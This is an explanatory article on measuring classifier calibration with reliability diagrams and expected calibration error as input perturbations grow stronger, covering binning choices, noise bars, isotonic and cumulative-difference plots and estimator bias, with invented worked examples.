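# Reliability diagrams and calibration error curves under increasing perturbation

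## Confidence, accuracy and what a perturbation test adds

A reliability diagram plots a model's accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct, against its confidence in them. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the graph as one number, an average gap between confidence and accuracy. To produce a calibration error curve under perturbation, a tester makes the inputs harder in steps, for instance by blurring or darkening photographs, and plots the error at each step. Machine-learning researchers use these curves to see whether a model's confidence remains a usable guide to its accuracy when the inputs no longer resemble its training data.

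### From scores to confidence

The measurement is easiest to explain on a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Given a photograph, a neural network that sorts animals computes one raw score for each class. The field calls these scores logits. They can be any numbers, negative ones included, and they need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With K classes and scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

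$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results sum to 1. Suppose the scores for one photograph are 4 for dog, 2 for cat and 1 for fox. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so the probabilities are about 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and its *confidence* is that probability. Here it predicts dog with confidence 0.844. *Accuracy* is the share of predictions that are correct in all or part of a test set, a collection of inputs with known answers that is kept out of training.

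Softmax outputs obey the arithmetic of probabilities, but nothing in the formula ties them to how often the answers are right. They depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 104, 102 and 101 give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1. They also sum to 1 over the listed classes whatever the input is. With three classes, even a completely black frame gets three probabilities, and the confidence cannot fall below one third.

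### What "calibrated" means

Calibration is that missing tie. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

A model is perfectly calibrated if, of all the predictions it makes with confidence p, a share p is correct. For example, if it makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, we would expect 80 to be right. If only 65 are right, the model is overconfident on that set, and the calibration gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is 0.80 − 0.65 = +0.15. If 90 are right, the gap is −0.10 and the model is underconfident. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, a count anywhere from 72 to 88 would be unremarkable, so a small gap in a small set is weak evidence of miscalibration.

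The definition requires confidence to match accuracy for every p because an average over the whole test set can hide mismatches. Suppose half the predictions have confidence 0.9, half have confidence 0.5, and 70% are right in each half. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, yet the first half has a gap of +0.2 and the second a gap of −0.2, so either confidence would mislead someone who relied on it. Calibration therefore has to be measured separately at each level of confidence. Guo and colleagues point out that confidence varies continuously, so no finite sample holds enough predictions at exactly 0.8 to compute the probability in the definition. The usual solution is to group predictions with similar confidences into bins.

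Calibration is therefore a property of a group of predictions. A single prediction at 0.8 is either right or wrong, and neither outcome can confirm or refute the 0.8. Dawid (1982) made the same point about weather forecasts in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. He describes collecting all the days on which the forecaster gave a chance of rain near some value, then looking at how often it rained on those days in the long run. He counts it as an advantage that nobody has to decide what the "true" probability of rain was on any one day.

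A single error cannot show that a model is overconfident. *Consistency Calibration* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows a picture of a dog that a network classified as a cat with confidence 0.997, and calls the example miscalibrated. But a perfectly calibrated model would still get about three in every thousand such predictions wrong, and this could be one of them. Establishing overconfidence would require many predictions near 0.997 and a count of how many were wrong.

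Guo and colleagues made such counts for a range of networks and found that most were overconfident. They suggest a cause but do not claim to have proved it. Training lowers a loss, the negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence on them. On new examples, some of these confident answers are wrong. Late in one of their training runs, on CIFAR-100 (a standard set of small images in 100 classes), classification error fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss on held-out images rose as the network's probabilities became less trustworthy.

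A calibrated model is not necessarily useful. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) note in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* that this kind of forecaster is no help to anyone who already knows the long-run frequency. A full evaluation needs accuracy and other measures as well as calibration error.

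### Darkening a photograph in steps

A calibration result also depends on which group of predictions it was measured on. Take the 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 again, with 80 correct, and suppose that 50 of the photographs are bright and 50 are dark. The classifier could be right on 45 of the bright ones and 35 of the dark ones. It would then look calibrated over all 100 photographs but be overconfident by 10 points on the dark ones, where its accuracy is 70%, and a user who works at night would have only dark photographs. Formally, the probability in the definition of calibration is taken over a particular distribution of inputs and labels, so the same model can become miscalibrated when that distribution changes.

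Such a change is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data used to train or calibrate it. Shifts are common. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online services, whose data may vary with the time of day, the season and passing trends. With enough labelled examples from the new conditions, one could measure calibration again and correct it, but in practice those labels tend to arrive late or never.

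A tester can produce a shift on purpose with a *perturbation*, a controlled change to the input that should leave the correct answer unchanged. Its *strength* is the size of the change. For example, the tester can darken a photograph of a dog by multiplying the original brightness of every pixel by 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. Each version still shows a dog, so the original label still applies. The tester does this to every photograph in the test set and runs the classifier on all five versions, including the original. Because the photographs and labels are the same each time, any change in accuracy or confidence comes from the darkening. In a real shift from noon to dusk, shadows also move, headlights appear and different animals come out, so a darkening test covers only part of what would change.

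The labels also have to remain valid because calibration error compares confidence with accuracy. Perturbation tests use only shifted inputs, whose correct answer is still one of the model's classes. Ovadia and colleagues distinguish these from inputs of a completely different kind, such as a photograph of a teapot given to the animal classifier. One can check whether the model's confidence on the teapot is low, but there is no calibration error because no class is correct and so there is no meaningful accuracy to compare the confidence with.

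Accuracy will normally fall as the pictures darken, and the test measures whether confidence falls with it. Suppose that accuracy and mean confidence are both 90% on the original photographs, and that accuracy drops to 60% at the darkest step. If mean confidence also drops to about 60%, it has tracked the loss in accuracy, though the tester would still have to check each confidence level separately, for the reason given above. If mean confidence ends at 85%, the classifier is overconfident by 25 points on the darkest pictures. If it ends at 40%, the classifier is underconfident by 20 points.

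There is no general reason to expect the first outcome. On an unfamiliar input, the network's scores may draw closer together, which lowers the confidence, or they may stay far apart in favour of the wrong class. Training on bright photographs puts little direct constraint on the scores for dark ones. The outcome therefore has to be measured, and it may differ from one kind of perturbation to the next.

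### Who needs the answer

Calibration matters most to people who run systems that act on the confidence. Guo and colleagues mention a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its vision network gives a low confidence, and a diagnostic network that should pass control to a doctor. Systems of the second kind usually hand over cases whose confidence falls below a threshold, and the right threshold depends on calibration. Suppose a mistake costs 20 times as much as a human review. If the model is calibrated, an automatic answer with confidence p is wrong with probability 1 − p, so it costs as much as 20 × (1 − p) reviews on average. That is less than the cost of one review whenever p is above 0.95, so the system should hand over everything below 0.95.

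Suppose that as the light fades, many photographs still come out with confidence 0.97, but only 70% of those answers are right. Accepting one of these answers now carries an average loss equal to 20 × 0.30 = 6 reviews. The rule still sends none of them to a person, because 0.97 is above the threshold, so it fails on the inputs it was meant to catch. Underconfidence does less harm, but it sends the reviewer many cases that the classifier would have got right, which takes up time in a busy clinic.

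Medical screening raises the same problem between sites. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several centres, evaluates calibration because clinicians at a hospital outside the training data need to be able to rely on the probability behind each score. The developer does not control how images from a new centre differ from the training data, and may not be able to describe the difference in advance. Tests with graded perturbations cannot replace data from that centre, but the developer can run them beforehand. If mild darkening or blur sharply reduces a classifier's accuracy while its confidence stays high, its confidence may also be unreliable at the new centre.

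### Temperature scaling

Overconfidence on ordinary test data has a cheap remedy, and later comparisons need it. *Temperature scaling* divides all the raw scores by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. The new confidence is

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

A T above 1 brings the scores closer together and lowers the confidence. A T below 1 does the opposite, and T = 1 changes nothing. With T = 2, the scores 4, 2 and 1 from the earlier example become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "dog" drops from 0.844 to 0.629. Dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the scores, so the chosen class and the accuracy stay the same. Temperature scaling therefore cannot correct a misclassification. In Tao and colleagues' example, the network still classified the dog as "cat" after scaling, now with confidence 0.903.

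The practitioner chooses the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on a held-out set of labelled examples, then applies it to every input. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes the method as arguably the most common approach to calibration and notes that the fitted T is typically above 1, as expected for networks that tend to be overconfident. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% by fitting only T. However, they assumed that the held-out and test examples come from the same distribution, and perturbing the test examples deliberately breaks that assumption.

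### Where the measurement comes from

Meteorologists were checking probabilities against outcomes long before anyone did so for neural networks. Lai, Gross and Shen (2012) cite Murphy and Winkler's 1984 history of how the US National Weather Service adopted probability forecasts and developed measures of their reliability. Dawid's 1982 article already describes the graph of observed frequency against forecast probability, with the diagonal indicating good calibration, and reports Murphy and Winkler's 1977 finding that experienced weather forecasters were on the whole well calibrated. It also mentions a suggestion, credited to Cox among others, that users should transform a poorly calibrated forecaster's probabilities before relying on them, an idea similar to temperature scaling. Machine-learning papers usually cite DeGroot and Fienberg's 1983 article in *The Statistician* for the reliability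 diagram. For the ECE, the standard citation is *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015), though the same three had already defined it in a 2014 preprint, *Binary Classifier Calibration*. Both papers deal with two-class problems and compare the predicted probability of the positive class with the share of positive cases. In 2017 Guo and colleagues applied the measure to the confidence of the chosen class in networks with many classes, the form now generally used. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues added graded shift. They took 16 kinds of image distortion, each at five intensities, from work by Hendrycks and Dietterich, measured accuracy and ECE at each intensity, and found that good calibration on ordinary test data did not guarantee good calibration on distorted data.

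## Building and reading a reliability diagram

To draw a reliability diagram, the tester needs to know each prediction's confidence and whether it was correct. The predictions should be made on held-out data. A network is usually more accurate on its training examples than on new ones, so a diagram of the training set can hide overconfidence.

1. Run the model on every held-out input. Record the confidence of each prediction, with a 1 if the answer is correct and a 0 if it is wrong.
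2. Divide the confidence scale into intervals and sort the predictions into the matching bins. Guo and colleagues use M intervals of width 1/M, each including its upper end, so with steps of 0.2 a confidence of exactly 0.8 goes into the 0.6–0.8 bin.
3. Compute the mean confidence and the accuracy of each bin.
4. Plot one point per bin, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, and draw the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).
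5. Add a histogram of the number of predictions in each bin.

For a bin B that holds |B| predictions, the two quantities in step 3 are

$$\text{conf}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \hat{p}_i \qquad \text{acc}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} c_i$$

where p̂ᵢ is the confidence of prediction i and cᵢ is its 1 or 0. The vertical distance from a point to the diagonal is the size of the calibration gap. A point below the diagonal marks an overconfident bin, and a point above it an underconfident one.

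Reliability diagrams are commonly drawn as a line through the bins' points or as bars with marks for the distance to the diagonal. The documentation of PyCalib, a Python library, shows both. Neither style shows how many predictions a bin holds, which is why the histogram matters. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* that a diagram can mislead when some bins hold few predictions.

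### An invented example: the clean inputs

This example uses an invented data set of 1,000 predictions by a classifier with five classes. The classifier's confidence is the largest of five probabilities that sum to 1, so it is at least 0.2, and four bins of width 0.2 cover every possible value. The results on clean inputs are as follows.

| Bin | Count | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
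|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 50 | 0.34 | 0.40 | −0.06 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.52 | 0.50 | +0.02 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 150 | 0.71 | 0.66 | +0.05 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 700 | 0.96 | 0.92 | +0.04 |

The top bin shows why each point should be plotted at the bin's mean confidence. Most of its 700 confidences are near the upper end of the interval, so their mean is 0.96, while the midpoint of the interval is 0.90. The correct point, (0.96, 0.92), lies below the diagonal because the classifier is overconfident by 4 percentage points. Plotted at the midpoint, the same accuracy would lie slightly above the diagonal and make the classifier look underconfident. Using the mean avoids this error because a calibrated model's accuracy in a bin equals, on average, its mean confidence there, wherever in the interval the confidences fall. Some published diagrams use midpoints. The *Probability Verification* page of NOAA,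 the US weather and ocean agency, sorts forecasts into bins 10 percentage points wide and labels them 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Bins that narrow limit the plotting error to 5 percentage points, but that is still larger than many of the gaps a tester wants to measure.

From left to right, the clean diagram starts a little above the diagonal and then runs just below it. The classifier gets 813 of the 1,000 inputs right, and its mean confidence is about 85%. The lowest bin has the largest gap, 6 points of underconfidence, but only 50 predictions. The top bin holds 70% of the data, so its 4-point gap affects far more predictions.

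### The same inputs, strongly perturbed

The tester now applies a strong perturbation to the same 1,000 inputs and runs the classifier again.

| Bin | Count | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 150 | 0.32 | 0.20 | +0.12 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 250 | 0.51 | 0.32 | +0.19 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 250 | 0.70 | 0.44 | +0.26 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 350 | 0.92 | 0.60 | +0.32 |

Every point now lies below the diagonal, and the gap widens as confidence rises. In the lowest bin, mean confidence is 32% but accuracy is only 20%, the same as random guessing among five equally common classes. The classifier is right about a third of the time in the 0.4–0.6 bin and less than half the time in the 0.6–0.8 bin. In the top bin, mean confidence is 92% but accuracy is 60%. Confidence is still informative, because accuracy rises from bin to bin, but none of the four confidence values is a reliable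 estimate of accuracy.

The top bin has also shrunk from 700 predictions to 350, and each of the other bins has grown, so the classifier's mean confidence has fallen from about 85% to 67%. This response to the perturbation is in the right direction but much too small, because accuracy has fallen from 81.3% to 43.0%. If each bin had kept its clean accuracy while the counts changed, the classifier would have got 672 inputs right instead of 430, and its accuracy would have almost exactly matched its new mean confidence.

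A tester who looked only at the points would miss this migration and could misjudge the harm. The top bin has lost half its predictions, but the number of wrong answers in it has risen from 56 to 140. A confidence threshold is least likely to catch these errors.

The bins of the two diagrams also hold different inputs. The 350 inputs in the perturbed top bin may not all have been among the earlier 700, since some inputs may have gained confidence while others lost it, and the counts show only the net change. To follow individual inputs, the tester has to keep each input's two predictions paired and tabulate its old bin against its new one.

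### Common shapes

Points entirely below the diagonal, as in the perturbed example, indicate overconfidence at every confidence level. An overconfident model can still be more accurate than a better-calibrated one. The 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100 classified more images correctly than LeNet, an older 5-layer network whose bars were close to the diagonal. Points entirely above the diagonal indicate underconfidence, which temperature scaling can cause when T is too large.

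An S-shaped diagram crosses the diagonal. If the points lie above it at low confidence and below it at high confidence, the model's confidences are too spread out, and the low ones should be higher and the high ones lower. The opposite pattern means the confidences are bunched too closely together. In either case, the errors can cancel in the overall averages. Temperature scaling cannot fully correct either pattern because a single temperature T moves every confidence in the same direction.

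These readings apply to the confidence of the chosen class. Weather forecasters, and many people who work with two-class models, instead plot the predicted probability of one fixed event, such as rain, against how often it occurred. On such a plot, the readings are reversed for predicted probabilities below 0.5, so a point below the diagonal means underconfidence and a point above it means overconfidence. For example, if it rains on 10% of the days with a 20% forecast, the point lies below the diagonal. The forecaster was underconfident, because they gave "no rain" a probability of 80% and it stayed dry on 90% of those days. An S-shaped curve that runs below the diagonal on the left half of a rain diagram and above it on the right half therefore means underconfidence throughout.

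The shape of a reliability diagram alone does not establish that a model is useful. The rain forecaster who gives the same 30% chance every morning would get a single point on the diagonal without distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

### Choosing the bins

The invented example uses four bins, and a different choice of bins would give a different diagram. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) shows this with rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, over 92 days in 2016. Plotting the same forecasts with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins produced three very different diagrams, one of them with a sharp upward spike. The bins held about nine days on average, and some held fewer, so moving a single day across a boundary can shift a bin's observed frequency by more than 10 percentage points.

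*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) describes the choice of bin width as a trade-off between noise and resolution. Wide bins average away more of the noise but can conceal differences inside the bin. For example, a top bin with a gap of zero might contain overconfident predictions near 0.99 and underconfident ones near 0.85. Narrow bins separate the two groups but leave fewer predictions in each bin, so the points are noisier.

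Equal-width bins, as used above, have fixed boundaries and unequal counts. The alternative is to sort the predictions by confidence and divide them into groups of equal size. Four equal-count bins on the clean invented data would hold 250 predictions each. Two of them would lie entirely above 0.8, and a third would contain 200 predictions from that range, so the diagram would show more detail where most predictions fall. It would show less detail at low confidence, where a single bin would run from the lowest confidence to somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8.

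Equal-count bins have a further disadvantage in a perturbation test. On the perturbed data the lowest 250 confidences all lie below 0.6, so the lowest bin covers a different interval from before, and the two diagrams no longer match bin by bin. The histogram also becomes useless, because every bin holds 250 predictions at every strength and the migration no longer shows. Fixed boundaries are therefore better for comparing strengths. Dimitriadis and colleagues also report that the instability they observed persists with equal counts, typically because several forecasts share the same value at a boundary and have to go to one side or the other.

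If the number of bins stays the same as data is added, the diagram never converges to the true relation between confidence and accuracy, because each bin keeps averaging over an interval of the same width. Dimitriadis and colleagues calculate that, for equal-count bins and continuous confidences, the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as many predictions would justify only twice as many bins.

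### Telling a gap from noise

A point can also miss the diagonal by chance. If each prediction in a bin is independent, the number of correct ones varies in the same way as the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. For a bin with n predictions and accuracy a, an approximate 95% interval for the underlying accuracy is

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

In the lowest bin of the clean invented data, with 50 predictions and an accuracy of 0.40, the interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.54. The mean confidence of 0.34 is well inside it, so the 6-point gap could easily be noise. In the top bin, with 700 predictions and an accuracy of 0.92, the interval runs from 0.90 to 0.94. The mean confidence of 0.96 is outside it, so there is stronger evidence of miscalibration in this bin, even though the gap is only 4 points.

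Another approach is to ask how far the points would scatter if the model were perfectly calibrated. Bröcker and Smith (2007), in *Increasing the reliability of reliability diagrams*, introduced consistency bars for this purpose. *Reliability diagram for probability forecasts*, a function in the R package SpecsVerification, implements their method as follows:

1. Draw as many confidences as the data set contains, at random and with replacement, from the observed ones.
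2. Simulate an outcome for each. A prediction with confidence 0.7 counts as correct with probability 0.7.
3. Sort the simulated predictions into the original bins and compute the accuracy of each bin.
4. Repeat this 500 times, and for each bin draw a bar covering the middle 95% of the simulated accuracies.

The simulation assumes calibration, so the bars sit around the diagonal, and a real point outside its bar would be surprising for a calibrated model. A reader with only the binned tables can get nearly the same bars without simulating. If we pick a confidence at random from a bin and then draw a correct answer with that probability, the overall chance of a correct answer is the bin's mean confidence. The bar is therefore close to the interval above, with the mean confidence in place of a. For the invented data, this gives the following ranges.

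| Bin | Clean: range if calibrated | Clean: accuracy | Perturbed: range if calibrated | Perturbed: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.21–0.47 | 0.40 | 0.25–0.39 | 0.20 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.42–0.62 | 0.50 | 0.45–0.57 | 0.32 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.64–0.78 | 0.66 | 0.64–0.76 | 0.44 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.92 | 0.89–0.95 | 0.60 |

On the clean inputs, only the top bin falls outside its range. The apparent shallow S is therefore solid evidence of mild overconfidence at high confidence, but of little else. On the perturbed inputs, all four bins fall outside their ranges, most by a wide margin.

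Each bar applies only to its own bin, so with ten bins and 95% bars, a perfectly calibrated model would still have at least one point outside its bar about 40% of the time. A single point just outside its bar is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration.

Both methods also assume that the predictions are independent. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, show that even perfectly reliable forecasts can stray further from the diagonal than sampling noise alone would suggest when successive observations are similar, as hourly wind speeds are. They consider the assumption more acceptable for forecasts of yes-or-no events, where the cases in any one bin may be spread thinly over the test period. In an image test, near-duplicates could break the assumption. A hundred consecutive frames from one video of a dog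 contain much less information than photographs of a hundred different dogs, so bars computed as if the frames were independent would be too short.

### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues replace hand-chosen bins with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. They assume that accuracy does not fall as confidence rises, and the data determine the rest of the curve's shape. Their paper deals with yes-or-no events, but the method also applies to a classifier's confidence in its chosen class, because the prediction is either correct or not.

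The calculation, known as the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose six predictions, in order of rising confidence, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Each outcome starts as its own group. The second group has a mean of 1 and the third a mean of 0, which breaks the rule that the curve may not fall, so the algorithm merges them into a group with mean 0.5. The fourth outcome, 0, is below 0.5, so it joins the group and lowers the mean to 1/3. No other groups break the rule, so the fitted accuracies are 0, then 1/3 three times, then 1 twice.

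The diagram plots these fitted accuracies against the original confidences. Each flat stretch acts as a bin, with its height showing the share of correct answers within it, and the algorithm sets the number of bins and their edges. In the Niamey data, one of the forecasts was the share of 52 weather simulations that produced rain. The algorithm merged the forecasts in which 21 to 42 simulations produced rain, and it rained on 48% of those days. A forecast of 80% therefore meant about the same as a forecast of 40%, which would have been hard to see from ten separate noisy points.

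In simulations, Dimitriadis and colleagues found that the isotonic curve was closer to the truth than binned diagrams at every sample size they tried, whether they fixed the number of bins or let it grow with the data. The exception was when the true curve was almost flat, where a very small number of bins did slightly better. Their software can add consistency bands around the diagonal, similar to those of Bröcker and Smith, to help readers judge whether a model is calibrated. It can instead add confidence bands around the curve, which help readers judge how large the miscalibration might be.

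The method assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Dimitriadis and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that practitioners routinely dismiss a falling curve as an artefact. The assumption is reasonable for a competent forecaster under familiar conditions, but less safe under strong perturbation. If heavy noise led a classifier to label many pictures "fox" with a confidence of 0.95, its most confident answers could be among its least accurate, and the isotonic diagram could not show that drop in accuracy. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) notes that violations of the assumption appear as horizontal segments, so a long flat stretch at high confidence is a reason to check an ordinary binned diagram as well.

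Isotonic regression was used to correct probabilities before it was used to draw reliability diagrams, and the two uses need different data. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) proves that the fitted values have zero calibration error on the data used to fit them, so a tester who corrects a model this way has to check the result on other predictions.

### Plotting cumulative differences

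A cumulative-difference plot does without bins altogether. Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, proposed it as an alternative to the reliability diagram, and Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues later developed the case for it. The tester sorts the n predictions by confidence, subtracts each confidence from its outcome, and keeps a running total:

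$$C_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (c_j - \hat{p}_j)$$

The graph plots C_k against k/n, the fraction of predictions included so far, and its slope matters more than its height at any one point. The slope of the straight line between any two points is the accuracy of the predictions between them minus their mean confidence. This is the calibration gap with its sign reversed, so the graph falls where the model is overconfident, rises where it is underconfident and stays roughly level where it is calibrated.

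For the perturbed invented data, the graph falls more and more steeply, to −0.018 after the first 150 predictions, −0.0655 after 400, −0.1305 after 650 and −0.2425 at the end. Over the last 350 predictions it drops by 0.112 across 0.35 of the width, a slope of −0.32, which matches in size the gap of +0.32 in the top bin. The clean graph barely moves over the first 150 predictions and then slopes gently down to −0.0345. Its 50 least confident predictions have a noisy 6-point gap that might dominate a binned diagram, but they cannot dominate this graph because they take up only a twentieth of its width.

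For a calibrated model, sampling noise gives the final height a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), or about 0.016 for 1,000 predictions. The clean graph ends more than twice that far below zero, and the perturbed graph about fifteen times that far.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues recommend the cumulative plot as standard practice, though they acknowledge it is unconventional. It takes some getting used to because the horizontal axis shows rank, so the reader must look up confidences on a second scale, and because most people judge a distance from a diagonal more readily than a slope. Overconfident and underconfident predictions can still cancel within a stretch of the graph, just as they can within a bin. The advantage is that the reader can choose the stretch after seeing the whole graph, although a stretch chosen because it looks steep will tend to exaggerate the miscalibration.

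In an example with about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues found that predictions with confidence of at least 0.97, a third of the total, were well calibrated. This was hard to see in the binned diagrams. The photographs came from ImageNet's standard training set, which the network had learned from, so the example shows how to read the plot but is not evidence about the network's calibration on new pictures.

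## Computing the expected calibration error and its margin of error

The ECE is the average size of the bins' calibration gaps, with each bin counting in proportion to the predictions it holds. For N predictions in M bins, with n_m of them in bin m, the formula is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

where acc_m and conf_m are the accuracy and mean confidence of bin m. The absolute value removes the sign of each gap, so an overconfident bin cannot offset an underconfident one.

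On the clean inputs of the invented data set, the four bins hold 5%, 10%, 15% and 70% of the predictions, which gives

$$0.05 \times 0.06 + 0.10 \times 0.02 + 0.15 \times 0.05 + 0.70 \times 0.04 = 0.0405$$

On the strongly perturbed inputs, the same calculation gives

$$0.15 \times 0.12 + 0.25 \times 0.19 + 0.25 \times 0.26 + 0.35 \times 0.32 = 0.2425$$

The average gap is therefore about 4 percentage points on the clean inputs and 24 on the perturbed ones. The top bin contributes 0.028 to the clean total, and the lowest bin contributes 0.003.

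### The overall gap sets a minimum

A tester can also ignore the bins and subtract accuracy from mean confidence over the whole test set. This gap is 0.8475 − 0.813 = 0.0345 on the clean invented inputs, a little less than the ECE. On the perturbed inputs it is 0.6725 − 0.430 = 0.2425, which equals the ECE.

The ECE can never be smaller than the size of the overall gap. Write g_m for the gap of bin m and w_m for its share of the predictions, n_m/N. Averaging the bins' mean confidences with these weights gives the mean confidence of the whole test set, and the same holds for accuracy, so the overall gap is the sum of the terms w_m g_m. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values:

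$$\left|\sum_{m} w_m g_m\right| \le \sum_{m} w_m \left|g_m\right| = \text{ECE}$$

The ECE equals the size of the overall gap exactly when no two bins have gaps of opposite sign. If O is the sum of w_m g_m over the overconfident bins and U is the sum of |w_m g_m| over the underconfident bins, then the ECE is O + U and the overall gap is O − U. The ECE therefore exceeds the size of the overall gap by twice the smaller of O and U. On the clean invented inputs, O is 0.0375 and U is 0.003, because only the lowest bin is underconfident. On the perturbed inputs, every bin is overconfident, so U is zero.

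The inequality is useful for checking published results. If a paper gives a mean confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 70% on a test set, the ECE on that set must be at least 0.15 whatever bins the researchers chose, so a lower figure would indicate a mistake. Reporting O and U separately is also useful, since the ECE alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

### Why a calibrated model does not score zero

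Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually show small gaps by chance. Over many test sets, the positive and negative gaps average out to zero, but their absolute values do not. The measured ECE of a calibrated model is therefore almost always above zero, even though its true calibration error is zero. The true calibration error is the value we would get with unlimited data at every exact confidence, and the *estimation bias* is the average difference between the measured and true values.

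Its size is easy to approximate. In a bin with n_m predictions and mean confidence p, a calibrated model's accuracy varies around p with a standard deviation of about √(p(1−p)/n_m). For a roughly normal distribution, the average distance from the centre is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. If all the bins have similar counts and confidences, the expected ECE is therefore close to

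$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_m}}$$

With 15 equal-count bins and confidences near 0.8, the measured calibration error of a perfectly calibrated model averages about 0.039 for 1,000 predictions and 0.012 for 10,000. Reducing it to 0.005 would take about 61,000 predictions. This average grows with the square root of the number of bins, so using four times as many bins on the same data doubles it. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove that if the tester narrows the bins as data is added, so that the number of predictions per bin stays bounded over some range of confidence, the average stays above a fixed positive number, which they call a noise floor.

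The bias is smaller for a badly calibrated model. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, describe the mechanism as folding, in which the absolute value moves the negative part of the noise to the positive side. If the true gap is large compared with the noise, very few estimates have the wrong sign, so there is little to fold. In their illustration, a true gap of 0.010 has an expected measured size of 0.025, while a true gap of 0.045 has an expected measured size of 0.047.

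For the invented data, noise alone would give a calibrated classifier an ECE of about 0.015 on the clean inputs and 0.021 on the perturbed ones. Subtracting 0.021 from the perturbed ECE of 0.2425 would be a mistake, because all four perturbed gaps are more than three standard errors from zero, which leaves that ECE almost free of bias from noise. If a tester uses the same number of inputs at every perturbation strength, noise will therefore tend to inflate the well-calibrated part of an ECE curve more than the rest.

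Sadatsafavi and colleagues also show the effect in medical data. They fitted a model of 30-day mortality after a heart attack to 8,830 patients and checked it on samples of different sizes from another 32,000. Their measure, the integrated calibration index, averages absolute gaps along a smooth curve instead of over bins. It averaged 0.0130 in samples of 500 patients and was 0.0044 on all 32,000. At 500 patients, noise alone would have produced about 0.0120. They warn that comparisons between groups of patients can mislead, since the smallest group will tend to look the worst calibrated even if the model is equally well calibrated for all of them.

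### How large the bias is for realistic networks

The formula above assumes that every bin has a similar confidence, but the confidences of real networks tend to cluster near 1. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias under more realistic conditions. They took the published outputs of ten image classifiers, covering four network designs and three data sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). For each classifier, they fitted one curve to the distribution of its confidences and another to its accuracy at each confidence. They treated these curves as the truth, which let them compute the true calibration error. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from the curves at each sample size, applied several estimators, and compared the average estimate with the true error. Estimators that need a fixed number of bins used 15.

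Every binned estimator tested had less bias with bins of equal count than with bins of equal width. With equal widths, most predictions from a confident network fall in the top bin, and the lower bins hold too few to estimate accuracy well. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. With 5,000 predictions, ordinary equal-width binning could still give an estimated error of about 2% for a model whose true error was zero. With 200 predictions, an estimate of 12% could correspond to a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

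Bias also affected the choice of recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of the ten classifiers. The ordinary ECE identified the best method for three classifiers, and their own estimator, described below, did so for seven. In a separate simulation with evenly spread confidences, they needed more than 10,000 predictions to detect a true calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

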